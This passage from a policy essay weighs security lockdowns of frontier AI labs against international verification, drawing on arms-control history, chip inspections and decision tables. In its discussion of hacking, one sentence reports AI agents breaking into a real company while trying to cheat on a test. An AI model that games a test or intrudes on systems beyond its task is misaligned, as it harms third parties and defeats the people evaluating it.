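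*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how such a check worked. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so a radiation detector could tell the missiles apart. Specialists call equipment an information barrier if it measures something secret and shows the inspector only the answer the treaty requires.

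The Soviet government also changed its mind about how much it had to lose from inspections. Its political leaders concluded that the generals who opposed them were mainly protecting waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since written a book on how domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). How much inspection a state can accept therefore depends partly on who leads it.

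These cases support the theory, though the reasons governments give may not be their real ones. A government that simply doesn't want an agreement can always say it is worried about spies.

### Where AI falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology determine how severe this tradeoff is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper classifies 24 technologies and examines what agreements states reached on each.

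| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. Long-range ballistic missiles. | Intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate. Nuclear materials. |
| **Many uses** | Agreements with limited inspections or none. Warships, aircraft. | A "dead zone" with hardly any agreements. Drones, cyber weapons. |

Nuclear plants show why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about the host country's tanks or aircraft, and many governments have let them in.

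Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Inspectors could tell whether a system was military only by examining its code, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse to reveal it because the same algorithms will be used in many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

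*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing behind frontier AI between the cases that are easy to verify and those that are hard. A large training cluster is hard to hide, but it may serve customers, scientists, spies and generals at once. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilize its computers and which sites do military work.

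The two views are easier to reconcile once we ask what the agreement would limit. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones, and Vaynman and Volpe are probably right that this is hopeless. Inspectors wouldn't need to make that distinction if the agreement limited every training run above a certain size, whoever carried it out. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been much easier to check than a ban on military ones, but nobody wanted to give up cars and tractors. A general limit on training would likewise sacrifice some medical and scientific benefits. It would also do nothing about integration, since inspectors would still be visiting buildings full of other people's secrets.

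### How security helps and hinders inspectors

A state that hides its AI sites and closes off its workforce has to deliberately reveal more for others to verify what it is doing. When researchers publish and change jobs freely, foreigners learn a lot without anyone's permission, and inspectors only have to fill in the gaps. After a lockdown, inspectors have to supply nearly all the information, and they may need to visit the places the lockdown was meant to protect.

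Securing a model's weights can make verification easier, because it lets a state tolerate more transparency. A laboratory has to treat every inspector as a possible thief if anyone who gets into the building can copy the model. But when the weights sit on an isolated network with hardware limits on how much data can leave, an inspector can walk through the data hall and take away very little.

Strong security can also make inspection more informative. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that anyone who wants to monitor how a model is used has to know where all its copies are. They suggest keeping the weights in one highly secure data center and monitoring it closely. If a laboratory can't prevent theft, it can't honestly promise that every copy of its model will be used in line with an agreement.

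Strict security also creates records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists monitoring software on employees' computers as one way to check compliance, with inspectors overseeing it. Companies already use similar software to catch leaks. A laboratory that has logged every experiment for two years can show an inspector what it did in that time, which a laboratory with looser security may be unable to do.

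These benefits have limits. Guarding the weights does little to keep an inspector from learning algorithmic secrets, and RAND's top security level bans outside devices, which would include an inspector's measuring equipment. The two sides would probably have to build the equipment together and leave it on site, which is much easier to arrange before the data center opens.

### What inspectors could check

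Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined still needed years of research. They were more hopeful about what governments could do immediately, because letting people into a building can often make up for missing technology.

| Method | What someone must see | Security practice in the way | How secrets stay protected | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
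| **Chip inventories** | Every advanced chip, from factory to data center | Undisclosed sites and purchases | Inspectors count the chips but not what they compute | Usable now, given access |
| **Location checks** | Signals from each chip | Isolated networks | Only a rough location gets out | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| **Satellites and power readings** | Buildings, cooling, electricity use | Underground sites, private power supplies | Nobody enters the building | In use, but says little about the work inside |
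| **On-site inspection** | Halls, cables, usage logs | Restricted areas, bans on outside equipment | Managed access: the host limits routes and screens unrelated work | Usable now, given access |
| **Attestation by chips** | A signed record of each chip's work | Distrust of foreign-designed hardware | Cryptographic proofs | In development |
| **Staff interviews** | People who know the research | Secrecy rules, travel bans | A host official attends | Usable now, given access |
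| **AI inspectors** | Code, experiment logs, documents | Isolated networks, need-to-know rules | Only the verdict leaves the site | Early |

Scher and Thiergart think counting chips is more promising than searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would record the chips at the start and use cameras to check that the chips stayed in place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* advises inspecting only the largest clusters, in a way that protects trade secrets. Belfield thinks unique chip identities would make this much easier.

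A location check could replace some of the visits. A chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. An owner reveals much less this way than by admitting an inspector. But a data center that allows no outside connections would also block the signals, so its owner would have to make a narrow exception.

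Satellites and power readings can show that a site is large and busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can show what the chips are doing when a state is trying to hide it. American and Russian arms treaties from the 1970s onwards forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. An AI agreement could copy that rule without requiring new technology or letting foreign inspectors into the site.

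Inspectors inside a data center could check whether the owner's records account for all of its computing. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 13 million of those were used, 1.4 million remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden run of 5 million chip-hours, but a run could be split across sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them. To confirm the owner's records, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart consider such a place very hard to create.

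Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, which needs little data to go in and out, but not efficiently as part of a large training run. An inspector could check the limit by looking at the cables, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think imposing it would take only small changes to existing equipment.

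Attestation would use a secure processor beside each AI chip to record samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the owner had declared. The processor could then issue a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In August 2026, Daley still regarded it as a conjecture that any such system could reveal only evidence of compliance to a state trying to extract more.

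Similar hardware could let one country test another's model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the model's owner. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a major power's intelligence services. This method would help the analyst most, because she could learn how capable the model is without helping her government build one.

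Interviews need no new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff, and Scher suggests that an official from a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. An American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Secrecy is still a serious obstacle, because people who have signed secrecy agreements and can't travel are hard to interview freely. Interviews will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

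An AI inspector could act as an information barrier for software by reading a laboratory's code and experiment logs and reporting only whether they contain something forbidden. Scher notes that programmers already use AI tools to review code for bugs. The harder problems are making sure that the inspector is competent, that it sees all the code, and that nobody has tampered with it. Each government would also want to know who trained it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the neutron readings under the INF Treaty were physical measurements that experts could check independently, and that AI has nothing comparable.

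Better AI can make inspection riskier for the inspected state. Daley warns that a series of apparently harmless reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements. A state also has to consider what its rivals could learn from the same data in five years, with more capable systems. Better analysis can therefore make cheating easier to detect while making states willing to share less data.

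### Chips that nobody declared

Most of these methods start from a list of known chips and sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have parties move AI chips into declared data centers and let each party confirm that the others had done so. According to the draft, this should be straightforward for large sites, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. The draft leaves smaller sites largely to domestic oversight.

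The list will be less reliable the longer countries build in secret before they sign. Suppose a country has acquired a million advanced chips, and outsiders can estimate the total to within 5 per cent. Its declaration could be 50,000 chips short without contradicting the estimate. Scher and Thiergart give a cluster of 5,000 chips, a tenth of that shortfall, as an example of what inspectors might still need to watch. The country may be honest and have scrapped some chips and lost the paperwork for others, but it would struggle to prove that.

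Iraq also faced this difficulty. It had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991 and most of its biological program for years afterwards. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that it was still pursuing such weapons. They knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so finding nothing did not reassure them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose early agreements against developing AI in secret or in hardened facilities. Their proposal is meant for a sabotage standoff like MAIM, which works only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* also favours understandings not to fortify data centers, but Barnett and Scher's agreements would cover concealment too.

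An early ban on secret projects would help even if nobody could enforce it perfectly. A government that discovered an undeclared data center could treat the failure to declare it as a violation, without first having to work out what it was for. Such a ban is also easier to accept while neither side has much to hide. But it would be hard to combine with plans to protect AI projects by dispersing and concealing them, and each government would have to believe that the other's declaration was roughly complete on the first day.

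Waiting for a full inspection system would mean a long delay. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its standard model for inspections. But according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the quickest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so a list of sites that governments updated once a year could miss one completely.

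### Checking research as well as chips

Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, a lasting halt to frontier development would probably have to restrict some research too. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, though he warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Eight of the 28 are meant to uncover or discourage secret projects, and most of the rest concern companies and chips that the authorities already know about.

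Research is much harder to detect than a data center. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that needed fewer than eight top-end chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the large experiments needed to test them are easier to detect.

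Checking therefore has to rely heavily on people. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to know who they are. He guesses that banning the work would cut it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. For undeclared sites, he points to the short-notice inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at any facility in any member state. No member has yet asked for one, so nobody knows how well a government would cooperate.

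Some of these measures would make AI research look more secretive to countries outside the agreement. Scher's list includes reviewing papers before publication and confining researchers to controlled workplaces. An outside country would see American and Chinese scientists stop publishing, much as Flerov saw fission researchers do in 1942, and might draw the same conclusion he did. The parties would have to publish enough about the inspections to explain why the papers had stopped.

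### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The closest thing on Scher's list is a full-time auditor stationed in a laboratory. He compares this with the American nuclear regulator, which has had inspectors living near and working at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The regulator is a government agency with legal powers, whereas the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on what the companies agree to show them.

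Even so, evaluators who use the newest internal model could tell a foreign government whether that model is far ahead of the public one. A critical report would be especially believable, since the company would have preferred a favourable one.

After the lockdown, the analyst put the chance of a hidden breakthrough at 23 per cent. Suppose the evaluators then announce that they have found none, as they always would if there were none. If she thinks they would miss or conceal a real one only one time in ten, her estimate falls to about 3 per cent. If she thinks the company or the American government could keep such a finding quiet eight times in ten, it falls only to 19 per cent. METR earlier agreed to let OpenAI redact some of its findings, which would incline her towards the second view.

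The evaluators could not rule out that another laboratory or a secret government site was further ahead. They have no authority over how the armed forces use a model after receiving it. They also can't vouch for a company that ends the arrangement, although its withdrawal would itself be a warning.

Beijing might not trust an American nonprofit. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could remove the tradeoff if it had full access and reported only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it, and Iraq's experience with UN inspectors is discouraging. Adding Chinese evaluators would make the reports more credible in Beijing, but the companies would then worry more about their designs. The promises of September 2026 are more useful as practice, because they let companies find out how much an outsider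 can see without learning how to copy the model, which any international inspector would also need to know.

### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

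He expects the same argument over AI. Opponents of an agreement can describe an unlikely way of cheating and demand inspections that would rule it out. Stricter inspections make the other side more afraid of spies, so it offers less access, and the remaining doubt gives the opponents a new reason to object. Some objections will be sound, since improved algorithms could let a laboratory build a dangerous model without exceeding a limit on computing. But a politician who wants no agreement can make exactly the same objection as a sincere engineer.

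In Daley's example, which is less ambitious than a ban, the United States and China could both keep training models but would declare runs above a certain size in advance and let monitors confirm the declarations. This would give each side some warning of what the other was doing. Monitors would have to detect violations during the run, since finding one after the model is finished would be too late. Daley accepts that a leading state that expected its advantage to become permanent would have no reason to take part.

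How much access a government will allow also depends on what it fears would happen without an agreement. Finke argues that states accepted the unprecedented intrusion of nuclear inspections because their leaders believed nuclear war was an intolerable danger. A government that sees advanced AI the same way might put up with some spying, but one that sees it mainly as a source of growth and military power probably won't.

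Daley recommends that governments, laboratories and chip makers start testing verification methods together before anyone negotiates a treaty, measuring what each method detects and what secrets it reveals. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, and their work later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty. For AI, he wants short, repeated exercises, which could begin unofficially or as separate national trials so that no government would have to open a laboratory to a rival at the start.

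## When locking down helps and when it backfires

A government that locks down early may lose the chance to hold joint trials of verification, because these need laboratories that still let outsiders in. Whether it should lock down anyway depends on conditions no government can be sure of. A simple rule would be to lock down only when AI progress is about to become very fast and attacking is easier than defending. Each of these conditions affects both how much a government gains by preventing a theft and how dangerous it is to frighten a rival.

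### One condition at a time

A faster takeoff makes theft more damaging, because a model that automates research can turn a few weeks' lead into many months of progress. In a slow takeoff, the thief gets a model that will soon be out of date. The effect on a frightened rival is less clear. The rival has less time to act once the takeoff begins, but more to lose by waiting. If a faster takeoff doubled the loss from a foreign breakthrough, the analyst's government would turn to sabotage at 10 per cent suspicion instead of 20 per cent.

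A longer lead also makes theft more damaging, since a thief who is only two weeks behind gains little more than two weeks. A rival that is two years behind is likely to find theft and sabotage more attractive than a close rival would, because it can't hope to catch up by working harder.

Theft may even help keep the peace. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. They would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but not to attack them. If tight security prevented the theft, Beijing would have to choose again among racing, sabotage and accepting second place.

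The balance between attack and defense is harder to assess because people use "offense-dominant" to mean two things. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) uses it to mean that one state can conquer another fairly easily. Writers on AI often mean that a model helps hackers or terrorists more than it helps the people defending against them. Both can be true at once, but a model that helps a terrorist make a virus doesn't necessarily help an army take a city.

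Easy conquest makes small changes in strength dangerous. Van Evera gives the example of two states, the first of which starts with twice the second's forces and ends up with half. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's strength, the first state can conquer the second before the change, and the second can conquer the first after it. A hidden AI breakthrough would be much more frightening when conquest is this easy.

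| What changes | Value of preventing theft | Cost of frightening a rival | Case for a full lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff is faster** | Much higher | Less time for the rival to react, but more reason to act early | Stronger only if the rival can't respond in time |
| **The lead is longer** | Higher, until the rival finds the same techniques itself | Racing looks less hopeful and sabotage more attractive | Stronger against theft, but riskier |
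| **Models help terrorists and hackers more than defenders** | Higher | Little change, since rivals fear the same people | Stronger for guarding weights, not for hiding progress |
| **AI makes it easier for one state to conquer another** | Higher | Much higher | Unclear |

Barnett and Scher see a similar tradeoff between misuse and war. They compare a world in which the American government leaves AI companies mostly alone with one in which it runs a national project to dominate the technology. Under the national project, they rate the risk of misuse as low instead of high, but the risk of war as high instead of medium. The ratings are only their judgment, but they illustrate how a policy that protects against terrorists can raise the risk of war with a rival state.

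### The trouble with the simple rule

In Jervis's theory, states fear one another most when offense has the advantage. A stolen model could also do the most harm under those conditions, so security causes the most alarm when it is most needed.

Van Evera argues that governments become more secretive when conquest is easy, because losing a secret could lead to their destruction. They also insist on stricter checks before signing an agreement, since even minor cheating could be fatal, but their secrecy makes those checks harder to carry out. Lockdowns therefore result partly from fear, and then increase it. Like Jervis, Van Evera thinks merely believing that conquest is easy is enough to cause all this, and he adds that the belief is wrong more often than not.

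Two arguments give reason to doubt that more offense always means more danger, though neither gives a frightened government much reason to relax. James Fearon suggested in 1995 that easy conquest should make states more cautious, because any war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who reasoned that way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. As offense gets stronger they become worse off, but beyond some point they start to recover, even though war is likely. If AI follows this pattern, the worst outcomes lie somewhere between a large advantage for defense and a large advantage for offense.

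The simple rule could still hold if a takeoff were too fast for the rival to respond. Suppose the rival needs two months to notice that something has changed, three to agree on what it means and four to prepare a covert operation. A three-month takeoff would be over long before the rival was ready.

But the rival's nine months begin when the lockdown does, and a serious lockdown has to start well before the takeoff. The specialist who spoke to Gladstone AI expected that reaching the second-highest of RAND's security levels would take at least a year and a half. If the rival can see the work, it could be ready to act before the work is finished. A government could avoid this by waiting until the takeoff begins, but then it could do little more than stop publishing and restrict access, and its weights would still be easy to steal.

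The rival may also have time afterwards. Mueller expects building AGI into major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years. Fearon likewise points to the engineering, production and training needed before a good military idea can be used. If they are right, even a takeoff of a few weeks would leave a long period in which the leading state had a superior system but had not yet turned it into superior weapons. The rival would be tempted to attack during that period. If the rival's leaders expected the AI to disable their forces through cyberattacks alone, they would think they had much less time and might strike earlier.

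A fast takeoff could also justify the rule, because secrecy can't spoil an agreement that couldn't be ready in time anyway. A complete inspection system for AI would probably take many years, as it did for nuclear energy. But governments could exchange declarations of large training runs, or let inspectors count chips, much sooner, so there may be time for these smaller steps even if there isn't time for a treaty. The claim that there is no time for an agreement can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that closes its laboratories on the grounds that nothing can be verified makes verification harder.

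A better way out of the difficulty doesn't depend on speed. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons will keep protecting the great powers from conquest, and that AI's main danger is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. If so, models would be offense-dominant in terrorists' hands but not between states. Rival governments would share an interest in keeping the weights from terrorists, and neither would have much reason to fear the other's efforts to do so. This supports strict protection for weights, but not hiding how capable a model is, because test scores don't help terrorists make weapons.

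### Where the evidence of 2026 points

The American lead over China seems to be less than a year. Finke uses an estimate of about seven months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. If the crackdown is part of the reason, American companies have extended their lead partly by checking who their customers are, which is much less alarming to a rival than making their projects secret.

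Comparisons of test scores make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence still found a gap of 9 per cent in May, but it narrowed to 3 per cent by September, after DeepSeek released a new model (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). These figures can't easily be converted into months. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4 on the test Bloomberg used, but the scores don't show how long DeepSeek would need to gain the other 2.3 points. The tests also leave out anything the laboratories have not released.

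A lead of seven to nine months is short if progress is slow, but it could be decisive if AI research suddenly became ten times faster. The lead is also a rough guide to how long security can keep a new capability from terrorists, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. In less than a year, developers can repair a lot of software, but a country probably can't prepare for a new disease.

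The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's code, but this doesn't show that a takeoff is under way, because a share of code doesn't measure speed. Suppose programming used to take half of a research team's time, and AI now does four-fifths of it instantly. The remaining programming takes a tenth of the team's old working time and its other work still takes half, so the team finishes in 60 per cent of the time and works about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming, the team would only double its speed. To work ten times as fast, it would also need AI to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and enough chips to run the experiments. The real speedup could be less than 1.7 times if people still write the hardest code, or more if AI already does much of the other work.

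Experts also disagree about how much time is left. In the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. Her estimate looks rather long after the models of 2026. But these forecasts are only about when AGI will arrive, which doesn't determine how fast it will improve afterward.

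AI most obviously helps attackers in hacking. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into a real company while trying to cheat on a test. But defenders also need to find flaws to repair them, so a lot depends on who gets the model first. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software and defenders can repair 100 a week. With a ten-week head start, they can repair them all before attackers have the model. If thieves take it on the first day, the average flaw stays open to them for about five weeks. Guarding the model's weights can therefore shift the balance towards defense, but only if defenders have access to the model and their customers install the repairs, which many hospitals and power companies are slow to do.

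Fearon thinks that if AI gets much better at breaking into systems, it should get similarly better at finding and closing the gaps. He also suggests that hacking could discourage war a little, because a general who suspects an enemy is inside his systems can't be confident that a complicated attack will work. He guesses that better targeting will favour defence on land, since attackers have to cross open ground. Barnett and Scher, however, think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

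Overall, the evidence from 2026 supports guarding model weights more strongly than it supports hiding progress. The lead is worth protecting, but it is short and won't last unless progress suddenly accelerates, and the clearest dangers from a stolen model come from hackers and terrorists. This could change quickly if laboratories automate the rest of their research.

### How early choices close off later ones

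Lockdowns are hard to reverse, which complicates the otherwise reasonable plan of locking down now and opening up later if progress turns out to be slow. Researchers who can't get security clearances find other jobs, and few will still be available if the rules are relaxed two years later. Foreign staff are probably the hardest to win back. Those an American laboratory excludes may go to work for its competitors abroad, where they can rebuild much of what they know.

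Classified records also make an AI agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would need a reliable history of chips and training runs that they aren't allowed to read. Officials could declassify that history, but they would have to review years of documents first, and the other side would wonder what they were removing.

The officials who make these decisions will also have their own interests. The security office gets blamed if a secret leaks, but probably not if a rival panics because it can't see what the project is doing, so the office's safest choice is almost always to keep the secret. Van Evera warns that secrecy also leads governments to consult fewer experts, which allows bad policies to survive. In an AI project, the people best placed to argue that a secret is no longer worth keeping may not be allowed to know it.

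With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States locked down nearly all information about making atomic weapons and the materials for them. This "restricted data" was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it.

Congress made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed to keep the bomb secret from the Russians and to continue working together on it after the war. The Act ended most of that cooperation. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The United States restored cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

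Britain might have wanted its own bomb anyway, because its leaders cared about their country's standing and doubted that the Americans would always protect it. But the Act kept American secrets from Britain for twelve years, including some the Soviets already had, so Britain had to do the work alone. The Act also came too late to stop the most serious theft, because Klaus Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets before Congress voted.

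A similar law for AI could stop allied governments from testing American models and might push some of them to build their own. It would do less damage if it made only weights and a short list of techniques secret by default, rather than everything a laboratory learned about its models, including how well they perform.

Openness can also be irreversible, since published weights and techniques can't be withdrawn. But test results are much less useful to a thief than either, so a government that discloses its progress while guarding its weights gives up little that it would later want back.

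### Choosing without knowing the speed

Suppose a government has to choose a policy before it knows whether takeoff will be fast or slow. The losses in this table are invented, based on the assumption that the main danger is theft if takeoff is fast and a frightened rival if it is slow.

| Policy | Loss in a fast world | Loss in a slow world |
|---|---|---|
| **Full lockdown** | 10 | 40 |
| **Openness** | 60 | 10 |
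| **Guarded weights, declared progress** | 20 | 15 |

If the chance of a fast world is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 31 for a full lockdown, 25 for openness and 16.5 for the mixed policy, which guards the weights but declares progress. The mixed policy avoids a terrible result in both worlds, although another policy does better in each.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of a fast world, the expected loss is 40 − 30*p* for a full lockdown, 10 + 50*p* for openness and 15 + 5*p* for the mixed policy. The mixed policy beats openness when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, and beats a full lockdown when *p* is below five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. With these losses, a government could choose the mixed policy even if it were very unsure about the speed of takeoff.

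This result depends on the mixed policy working as intended. Thieves might get more than the policy's designers hoped, perhaps because evaluators and customers accidentally reveal techniques along with test results. Rivals might also not believe the declarations.

| How well the mixed policy works | Loss in a fast world | Loss in a slow world | Chance of a fast world at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
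| **As intended** | 20 | 15 | 11–71% |
| **It leaks** | 35 | 15 | 17–50% |
| **It leaks badly** | 45 | 15 | 25–42% |
| **Rivals doubt the declarations** | 20 | 25 | 27–60% |
| **It leaks and rivals doubt it** | 35 | 25 | None; at best it ties at 37.5% |

A moderate failure in both respects is enough to remove the advantage. A government that chooses the mixed policy therefore has to spend money on isolating the weights properly and letting outsiders check what it declares. Barnett and Scher see similarly little room for error in a sabotage standoff like MAIM, where security has to stop terrorists without hiding each state's progress from its rivals. They doubt this balance would be stable and rate the risk of war in such a world as high. Declarations with outside checks would at least let a rival see progress without breaking in.

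### When to tighten

The table can also help a government decide how much evidence it needs before moving to a full lockdown. Suppose it starts with a 30 per cent chance of a fast world. If the mixed policy is working as intended, the government needs evidence about six times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one to reach the 71 per cent threshold. If the policy leaks enough to lower the threshold to 50 per cent, the government needs evidence only a little over twice as likely.

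The best sign of a fast takeoff would be a direct measure of research speed. A fast takeoff would be much more likely if a laboratory with the same staff and number of chips made twice as much progress as it had a year earlier, then doubled its pace again within months. A growing gap between internal and public models would also be evidence, though the company might only have delayed a release. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, that would be little evidence about research speed. But it would show that the security policy had failed to prevent leaks, which is a reason to repair security and lower the threshold for a full lockdown.

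A rival's silence is a poor reason to lock down, because it has many innocent explanations. If each government locked down whenever the other went quiet, one laboratory that went quiet because of a lawsuit could lead both countries to lock down their laboratories.

Finke discusses a similar problem in deciding when to relax an agreement to limit AI. Ideally, the condition for relaxing it would reflect the danger accurately and leave no room for argument about whether it had been met, but these aims tend to conflict. The condition would also have to resist manipulation by companies with money at stake. A laboratory that wanted government protection could exaggerate the speed of its research, and one that wanted to keep selling its best model could understate it. Outside evaluators with access to experiment logs would be harder to fool than officials who relied on the company's own figures.

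Waiting for warning signs also leaves too little time to build an isolated data center, so a project has to protect its weights before any trigger. The main step left for an emergency is hiding progress, and a rival that has seen the trigger announced will know why the project has suddenly gone quiet. Restricting access to weights and techniques while leaving the evaluators in place would alarm the rival less, though honest reports from the evaluators will frighten it too if the findings are bad enough.

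Any emergency secrecy should also have an end date. Finke considers fixed time limits for agreements, after which the parties must vote to continue. These limits are easy to verify, but they give those with a stake in the outcome a date to prepare for and a vote to influence. The same would be true of a secrecy law that lapsed after a year unless Congress renewed it. The security agencies would lobby for renewal, but they would at least have to argue for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no end date. Congress replaced it in 1954 but kept the category of restricted data, which is still in force.
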